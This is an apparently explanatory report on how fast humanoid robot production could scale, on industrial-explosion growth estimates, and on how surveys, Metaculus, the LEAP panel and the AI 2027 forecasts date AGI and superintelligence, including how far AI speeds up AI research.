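Wartime production is an imperfect comparison, because governments could order car factories to make tanks and no robot company can do that. Even with that power, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry. But replacing manual labour would be worth far more than any of these products, so investors might try harder. Forecasters on Metaculus give an 80% chance that a state or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031.

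### Factories and gears

The first delay would be building new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China, regardless of cost. Elsewhere a new plant usually takes more than two years. Converting an old one is quicker. Ford took eight to ten months to refit a plant in Louisville to make electric vehicles.

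By one estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. The floor area is based on the optimistic assumption that Agility Robotics' factory in the United States, which makes at most 500 humanoids a year, will reach 6,000, or 60% of the company's target. If that factory's output stayed at 500, the estimate would rise to nearly 250 plants the size of Tesla's.

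Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of these. A motor spins quickly but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg.

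Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year. These gears suit load-bearing joints such as the hips, and at six per robot, a year's output is enough for 500,000 humanoids. Factories also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which are often used in elbows. At four per robot, that is also enough for 500,000 humanoids. The real limit is lower because other industries need these gears too.

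How quickly robots could be built also depends on their design. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other companies built similar hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. A robot with simple grippers would be easier to mass-produce but might be able to do fewer jobs.

Reducers should be easier to scale up than computer chips because they need precision to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. A demand shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold.

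### If demand jumped at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. That starting point is within reach, because Counterpoint's third-quarter figure is equivalent to 64,000 a year and output would have to double only about every ten months.

If production then grew at wartime rates, it would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The study's estimate based on factories and parts is lower, because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity.

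| Yearly rate of production at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer output expands aggressively and factories open on time |
| Over 15 million | Would need things to go unusually well, and probably simple hands |

These are rates of production, and fewer robots would exist than the top figures suggest. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year to 10 million, factories would make about 7.5 million humanoids in the three years, or roughly one for every thousand people. The dates also depend on robots becoming capable by the end of 2027. If that took until 2035, most of the build-up would come later too, although factories might then start from a larger base.

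Building a billion humanoids, about one for every eight people, would take a century at 10 million a year. At that rate there would never be a billion in use, because the early ones would wear out. If each lasted ten years, the number in use would level off at 100 million. But if output doubled every year from 10 million, the total built would reach 630 million after six years and 1.27 billion after seven. The time needed to reach a billion therefore depends much more on how long the doubling continues than on output in 2030.

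In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) gives a faster estimate, suggesting that companies could be making a billion a year within five years by converting car factories. Todd bases this on the amount of material involved, since a car weighs as much as many humanoids. Todd also expects costs to fall by about 20% with each doubling of output, so ten doublings would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000. But weight is a poor guide to the supply of the scarcest parts. A billion humanoids with 22 reducers each would need 22 billion reducers, more than a thousand times what factories make now.

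### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion. They leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. They also don't estimate what superintelligent AI could do by directing the work. It might design a robot that needs fewer reducers, or guide inexperienced workers through skilled jobs before robots are common.

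Both omissions could make their estimates too slow. If robots could run mines, power stations and factories, they could make more robots, which could build more factories. Researchers call this an industrial explosion. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated in 2025 that such an economy could double in about a year. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving has since reached a similar figure from US government data.

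Binder (2026) claims in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI able to do every remote job could also control machinery. The robots would not need very good hands, since amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Labour would then be cheap. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

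Today a country that builds twice as many factories can't staff them, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. An automated economy could make its own workers and reinvest nearly everything. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates the fastest possible growth from tables of what each industry buys from the others. In simplified form, the calculation looks for the largest growth rate *g* at which the following balance holds:

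output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment needed

Suppose an automated factory complex worth $100 million has $61 million of output left each year after paying for materials and repairs. If it turns that surplus into more of itself as it goes along, it grows at a rate of 0.61 a year and doubles in about 14 months. Binder's figure for the whole economy, with free labour and today's working hours, is also 0.61. Adding realistic costs and delays one at a time lengthens the doubling time:

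| Included in the calculation | Years to double, present working hours | Years to double, shifts around the clock | Years to double, no downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| + cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| + costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| + delivery and construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| + people consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

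These rates apply to an economy that already has the right industries, and machinery would first have to grow from about 1% of American output to 17%. Binder therefore expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. The number of robots would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. That is faster than in Denain and Rivière's scenario, but Binder assumes that AI can already do all the cognitive work people do.

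### Materials, energy and permission

Minerals seem to be the weakest objection. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment per tonne as companies turned to poorer ores, but mining is such a small part of the economy that this would barely change the growth rate.

Energy is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. With round-the-clock shifts, switching entirely to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, even at the lower costs Binder expects by 2030. At today's costs, it would be closer to two years.

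Regulation could stop an industrial explosion if every country agreed to it. Binder doubts that they would, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than the others. Binder makes a similar argument about competition in an interview with Forethought. Ordinary permits and inspections would only slow the explosion down. Binder calculates that even if buildings took about four years to finish, the economy could still double in about 1.4 years, at least if other equipment arrived without delay.

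Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works only if those workers can do the remaining task, and a former cashier can't quickly become a specialist in repairing the machines that make reducers.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of a related podcast episode, Moorhouse (2026) objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation gives an upper limit on how fast an economy could grow if machines did everything, including handling cables and small parts, which robots still do badly. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but says they are in effect predicting that full automation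 won't happen.

### How many robots forecasters expect companies to sell

Market forecasts mostly describe a world without an industrial explosion. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's humanoid robot shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000. Since the bank nearly doubled its forecast for the current year, its forecasts for 2030 are probably unreliable.

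The Metaculus estimate of 3.47 million domestic humanoids sold by the end of 2030 is a running total that leaves out robots for factories and warehouses, so it can't be compared directly with the "clearly achievable" range, though the figures look similar. Suppose companies ship 54,000 humanoids in 2026, which is what Counterpoint's count implies if the fourth quarter matches the third. Even if every robot went to a home, shipments would have to multiply by about two and a half every year to reach 3.47 million. If only half did, shipments would have to grow faster. The forecasters therefore seem to expect something like the demand shock in Denain and Rivière's scenario.

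They are far from certain. In an earlier round of the question, which closed in November 2024, the Metaculus median was 4.7 million, with quartiles of 1.6 million and 11.3 million.

Bank of America forecasts 3 billion humanoids by 2060, though Fortune notes technical, regulatory and economic hurdles. If output reached 10 million a year in 2030 and then doubled annually, factories would have made 3 billion by about 2038. The bank's date is 22 years later, so its forecast could be met even if robots built robots much more slowly than Binder calculates.

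## What surveys and forecasters say about superintelligence

People who run surveys rarely ask directly when superintelligence will arrive. They usually ask when AI will match or beat human workers, and sometimes how long it would then take to far surpass them. Answers for the earlier milestone range from 2027 to 2116. Much of that range comes from how the question is worded, and some from who is answering.

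### What AI researchers have said

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent estimated a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The best-known surveys since then come from the research group AI Impacts. According to its *FAQ* on its methods, in 2023 the group wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% took part, and the group paid them for it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results alongside those of two earlier rounds.

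| Survey | Researchers | Even chance that machines beat humans at every task | Even chance that machines could take over every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

"Every task" includes physical ones, so the 2047 date is partly a forecast about robots. The date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the year ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, the researchers also collectively saw a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027.

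AI Impacts calculated these dates from an average, so they are not the answers of a typical researcher. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. Averaging can also give strange results when people disagree sharply. If four researchers out of ten are certain that the machine will exist by 2030 and the other six that it will arrive in 2100, the average reaches 50% only in 2100. If one of the six changes sides, the date jumps to 2030. One person has much less influence in a survey of well over a thousand people, but a modest shift in opinion can still move the date a long way.

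The same survey includes one of the few direct questions about superintelligence. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of beating them at every task, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If AI beats humans at every task in 2047, these estimates make superintelligence more likely than not by 2077. The median researcher also gave about an even chance that a version of Good's intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct. In this version, AI doing its own research makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

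AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. The median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). But AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

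### Why every occupation seems harder than every task

Although an occupation is only a bundle of tasks, researchers have put the two events at least 69 years apart in all three surveys.

AI Impacts told both groups of respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Neither question, as worded, therefore covers the customers, employers and laws that also affect whether machines take over an occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, nevertheless describes full automation as something that requires economic deployment. Some respondents may have overlooked the instructions and considered adoption too.

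The lead-in to each question is a better clue to why the answers differ. Before researchers answered about occupations, AI Impacts asked them to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a late date for automating all of them. Researchers who answered about tasks had no such exercise, and AI Impacts told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

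A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success. It asked the other half for the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The group that chose years saw an even chance of machines beating humans at every task within 17 years, by about 2040, while the group that chose probabilities put it 34 years away, at about 2057. Both groups were random samples of the same researchers, so the wording alone caused the 17-year difference, which is larger than the shift in forecasts caused by ChatGPT.

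Researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would get there in 19 years. Researchers seem to have worked out their answers on the spot, since people with a settled view about a date would not give 17, 19, 34 and 93 years depending on how they were asked.

### A panel that leaves out physical work

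The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. The panel includes computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, and members of the public for comparison.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of the institute's panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet this definition without being able to do physical tasks.

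The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, they expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Headlines about "AGI by 2050" omit that the estimate assumes AGI will eventually arrive. Including the 20% chance that it never does lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40%. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 50% in about 2057. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

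Other parts of the definition push the date later. A company might use such a system privately for years before selling it. Panellists might then argue about whether it beat a top translator of legal contracts, or a top social worker, at 90% of the job. AI could be transforming most office work while the panel still disagreed about the last few occupations.

The experts' other answers suggest they do expect something like this. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10. But their AGI forecast implies only about a 20% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2039. Some of them must think AI could matter as much as agriculture without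 meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

### The dispute over the panel's 2030 scenarios

In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, according to the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any software engineer and find new cures for cancer.

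Critics objected that the experts had not given those probabilities. The institute had asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. An expert who was certain that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" would answer 23. So might one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. Only the second expert sees a real chance of the world that the headline described. The institute accepted the point and reworded the result as the share of panellists that the average expert expected to choose "rapid".

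The scenarios also drew criticism because even the slow one was ambitious for 2030. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. Panellists had no option for less progress. One of the institute's researchers replied that they only had to choose the best match, so anyone expecting less could still choose "slow". Some respondents had thought that the slow scenario had already happened. That justifies how the votes were counted, but the labels still matter, because someone who would never have volunteered such a prediction may find it reasonable once it is presented as the pessimistic end of the range.

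The corrected result is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. The AGI question from 2026 is more useful because the institute asked for a probability and a date, although the panel's opinion still determines the outcome.

### Metaculus and the cost of adding a robot

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions, and anyone can join in. One is about "weakly general" AI and has no robot in it. The other is about general AI, with conditions that Longterm Wiki summarises as a Turing test (passing for human in conversation), exam questions, programming problems and robotics. These were the forecasts at some point between mid-May and late October 2026:

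| Question | 25% chance | Median | 75% chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 | About 1,800 |
| General AI | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | About 1,900 |
| From weakly general AI to superintelligence | 8 months | 28 months | 117 months | 357 |

The medians for weakly general and general AI are a little over three years apart. The robot test probably accounts for a large part of that gap, and the other tests for some of it. The gap is wider among the slower forecasts, growing from 18 months at the 25% mark to almost seven years at the 75% mark, as one would expect if forecasters were unsure whether robotics would keep up.

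Adding 28 months to the forecast date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for general AI. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, the sum shows that many Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence much earlier than the AI Impacts researchers, whose answers pointed to 2077.

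Forecast dates have moved a great deal. In 2020 the median for general AI was about 50 years away. By February 2026, 80,000 Hours found, it was 2033, about two years later than it had been 12 months before. It then moved more than two years earlier within months. Forecasts for weakly general AI have moved later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, which has passed. In a 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was April 2027, and it is now September 2027.

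The forecast date can move later even if AI isn't disappointing people. The full question is when someone will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system, so AI could have the ability well before anybody runs the required tests. New forecasters also join, which can move the median even if nobody changes their mind.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts about the last two years underestimated how fast AI would progress. A few of them used benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for measuring AI. FrontierMath contains extremely hard maths problems with answers that a computer can check, LiveCodeBench Pro contains difficult programming problems, and Cybench contains computer security challenges. The research organisation METR instead measures a "time horizon", the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a given success rate, based on how long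 the tasks take humans.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python programs in about 2027 | AI researchers, 2022 | AI could write them by 2024 at the latest |
| A famous open maths problem solved in about 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |
| 62% on Cybench at the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 82% |
| 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40.7% |
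| 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| $90 billion combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

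The time-horizon forecast is the most striking because the experts already knew how fast AI was improving. The record time horizon was 1.5 hours when their survey opened, and they expected it to slightly more than double in eight months, but it doubled before the survey closed.

Some of the misses are smaller than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents the programming result as a clear sign that experts underestimate AI, and notes that experts had also underestimated it on three older benchmarks. A reader pointed out that the programming set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. The leading models had already solved three between them, though no single model had solved all three.

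Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd has an interest in this result because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also reports bad misses of his own, including giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

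Todd says two mistakes led him to underestimate the pace of AI progress. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he only half believed this would last. He also misread small gains on hard tests. When a score rises from 2% to 4%, it is natural to expect another two points at each step, which gives 10% after three more steps, but a score that keeps doubling would reach 32%.

Other reviews rate the forecasters more highly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the medians in the AI Digest survey were mostly close, with Cybench as the main exception. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges researchers' predictions for 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey "just right" overall. Even so, researchers gave later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts repeated. So although AI researchers have underestimated progress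 in the past few years, they have not always done so.

Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. They underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much companies would pay for it, but not how quickly it would change the whole economy.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Nobody has surveyed a neutral group of people who understand both AI and forecasting. AI researchers know the technology, but publishing a good paper about one kind of algorithm is little preparation for predicting the whole field. Superforecasters are practiced at prediction but tend to know less about AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The 33 superforecasters who dated AGI gave it a 25% chance by the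 late 2040s, using the Metaculus definition that includes a robot. Some of their predictions about the computing power used to train AI soon proved wrong.

A year later Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave a 28% chance by 2030 under the same definition. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, so timing explains some of the difference. But people who expect AI to be enormously important are also more likely to forecast it, and 80,000 Hours suspects that this makes Metaculus's dates earlier too.

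The AI Impacts surveys are less exposed to that problem. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The group also checked who had declined and found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to reply. Those who did reply expected human-level machines sooner than other respondents did, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

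Views also differ by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, which is a good reason to listen to them. But people who think AI is about to transform the world have more reason to join such a company, and then work among people who agree. With 25 interviews, we can't tell how much each of these factors contributes to the difference.

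In January 2025, leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI within two to five years. They know the most about the next generation of systems, but they also have the most to gain from exciting investors. Their good recent record makes it harder to dismiss those dates as salesmanship.

Metaculus scores its forecasters, which gives them a reason to be accurate. This works well for questions that close soon, but a forecaster who predicts 2050 will wait decades for a score and may die before receiving it. Until then, the practical reward is for agreeing with what the crowd will think next month.

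### From months to decades

Some of AI's founders were badly wrong about when machines would match humans. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both, but it can't show how often such predictions fail because it includes only failures. It also leaves out predictions that were too pessimistic, such as researchers' expectation that AI would take until 2054 to solve a famous maths problem.

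The forecasts that recently missed all underestimated progress, but they are weaker evidence for earlier long-range dates than their number suggests. The misses are closer to one large surprise than to many independent ones, because results in mathematics, programming and revenue all depend on the same few companies' models. One unexpectedly good generation of models can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

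Predicting next year's benchmark scores correctly may also be weak evidence that someone is right about AGI. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected AGI soon and people who expected it late predicted 2025's results about equally well. They seem to disagree about what happens after AI does well on the tests, such as whether it can run a project for months or take over the messy parts of a job, and early benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement.

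People are often overconfident even when forecasting only two years ahead. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. When asked how AI would rank in a programming competition by 2027, readers gave ranges so narrow, and with so little overlap, that at most half could be right. If people are this overconfident about two years, the panel's range of 2039 to 2065 for the middle half of its AGI forecast is probably too narrow as well, and AGI could arrive earlier or later than it suggests.

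The LEAP panel also forecast a nearer milestone, when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Its experts see an even chance of this by 2030, while superforecasters say 2028. Todd forecast that AI would reach six hours by the end of 2026, within a range of about five to nine, and in October this looked on track. If he is right, AI will probably reach eight hours by 2027, and the experts will have been about three years too slow on a four-year forecast. That would be a serious error, but most of their AGI timeline is the 20 years they expect between AI completing an eight-hour programming task and AI doing every office job.

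## Forecasts based on AI speeding up AI research

Experts expect 20 years to pass between AI completing an eight-hour programming task and AI doing every office job. The gap would be much shorter if AI did most of the research in the meantime. AI companies make progress by writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI takes over some of that work, each new model can speed up the development of the next. This feedback loop is the basis of Good's intelligence explosion, and forecasters can now try to measure how far the loop has progressed.

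Using AI to speed up AI research won't necessarily make progress faster and faster, because improvements may get harder to find. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new model, and each model doubles the speed of research. If improvements stay equally hard to find, the next model takes six months and the one after that three. But if each improvement is twice as hard to find as the last, every model still takes 12 months. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) reports on a workshop about this question. Some observers think the growing use of AI inside leading companies will lead to fully automated research, while others see it as a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers already had.

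### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-known forecast based on AI speeding up AI research is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its own models for AI research. At first, they help it make a week and a half's worth of progress on algorithms every week. Then AI takes over all the coding, and superintelligence follows before the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down.

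A supporter who replied to a sceptical post on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, explained why the last part goes so fast. Once AI could do all the coding, people working without its help might still need about five years to build AI that could do all the research. But if the automated coders made progress ten times faster, it would take six months.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told. Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's writers, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the writers thought there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving even faster.

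The scenario's detail makes it easy to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities that could be measured had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 were essentially fulfilled by the end of September, though these were the easiest to check. The group counts its mid-2026 predictions as more of a miss, because China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort as the scenario predicted.

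The quantity that matters most to the loop is uplift, or how many times faster people work with AI than without it. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the overall grade of 65%. One of the scenario's writers replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. But revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, not that it is speeding up AI research.

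### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, a computer simulation of the loop. It adds up the coding done by people and by AI agents. Coding and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from them. The forecasters assume that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. What the company learns improves its algorithms, which has much the same effect as training on more chips. The resulting model then does more of the coding and makes more of the research choices.

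Each forecaster enters a range for every uncertain quantity, and the simulation runs many times with values drawn from those ranges. One such quantity is how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. By August 2026 the group had three ways of estimating this, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Measure | How it gives a date for the Automated Coder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
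| Task length | Extend METR's time horizons until AI can complete long enough tasks | Nobody knows what length is long enough |
| Uplift | Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up coding | People may misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Revenue | Extend the leading AI company's revenue to a level that would fit an Automated Coder | Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips serve customers |

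The original method used task length. In April 2026 Kokotajlo put the doubling time at four months and the median requirement at one-year tasks completed with 80% success. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and the record in May was 3.1 hours, so AI would need 9.3 more doublings. At a steady pace, these would take 37 months, until June 2029. Kokotajlo's earlier requirement of three-year tasks would be met at the end of 2029. But forecasters who expect each doubling to come faster than the last can get much earlier dates from the same data.

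METR's measurements are also uncertain. Its best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, according to Understanding AI. At four months per doubling, that range spans 15 months of progress. The pace could change too. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of the companies' spending on computing power and can no longer expand so quickly.

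The group's revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which is about a year's progress. The group expects this growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because he guessed the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

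### Working out a date from uplift

Uplift became the group's preferred measure, and its simplest version needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(*t* / doubling time)

Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

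The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people, including its own staff, how AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers were that AI had multiplied this value by 1.3 as of March 2025 and by 2 as of March 2026, and would multiply it by 2.5 as of March 2027. The value of work is not the same as coding speed, but these answers give two more doubling times to try.

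| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Months to an uplift of 20 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | Anthropic staff surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | 15 | November 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 6.9 months | Growth that METR's respondents recalled over the past year | 29 | January 2029 |
| 20.5 months | Growth that the same people expected over the next year | 87 | November 2033 |

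The other two inputs matter less unless they are very wrong. Starting from an uplift of 1.6 instead of 2, or requiring 32 instead of 20, delays the result by about four months. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers near the lowest possible value, delays it to the spring of 2030.

### How much faster AI makes researchers

Estimates of the current productivity gain from AI range from almost nothing to fourfold. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers said that Claude Opus 4.6 had made them twice as productive at the median. By April, after the company introduced the stronger Mythos Preview, their average answer was four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, meetings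 and thinking included, without AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, considers this very unlikely and estimated the true gain at about 1.6 times. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubts the fourfold figure and reports that Anthropic itself suspected the answers would fall if staff discussed them further.

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit, partly because the people who gained most from AI had stayed away. METR also had trouble timing developers who ran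 several AI agents at once.

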